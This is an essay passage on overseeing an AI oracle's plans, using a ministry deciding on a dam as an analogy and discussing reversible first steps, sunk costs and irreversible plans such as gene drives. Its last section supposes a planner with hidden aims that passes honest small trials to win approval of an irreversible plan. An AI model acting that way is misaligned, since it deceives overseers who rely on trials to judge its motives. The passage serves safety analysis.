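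However, the cost of abandoning the wall changes the last decision. Before construction, the dam is worth building only if the chance that it is bad is below about 1%. Once the wall is built, abandoning it would lose 100, so going ahead is worth it if that chance is below about 2%. The ministry can reasonably accept more risk at that stage, so permission to build the wall is already partly permission to flood the valley. The ministry also has good reason to write down the limits for leaks and movement in advance, because officials who have spent ten years on a dam may find excuses for a bad reading.

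### Plans with no reversible first step

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people using an oracle to prefer problems with reversible solutions, so that they can undo the solution if the answer turns out to be wrong or malicious. A ministry that took this advice might ask its planner for a better timetable for existing dams before asking it to plan a new dam. The ministry would get some benefit at little risk and find out how good the planner's forecasts are.

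One objection to carrying out plans in steps is that some of the most valuable plans have no reversible first step. For example, a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, might wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Scientists can test it in cages, but the first release into the wild may spread beyond anyone's control. Publishing a discovery is similar, because nobody can make it secret again. For such plans, working in steps can't replace review, and people have to decide based on simulations, proofs and contained tests.

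Reversible stages also test the plan better than they test the planner's motives. A planner that wanted the valley flooded for its own reasons would want the small trial to go well, and would design it honestly. The trial would give accurate information about silt and leaks, but very little about why the planner had chosen that valley.

A ministry that accepted only reversible plans would never build a large dam. It could instead put removable barriers on several smaller streams, which might supply enough water and electricity in some places. Where they didn't, the ministry would have to choose between an irreversible plan and a shortage.
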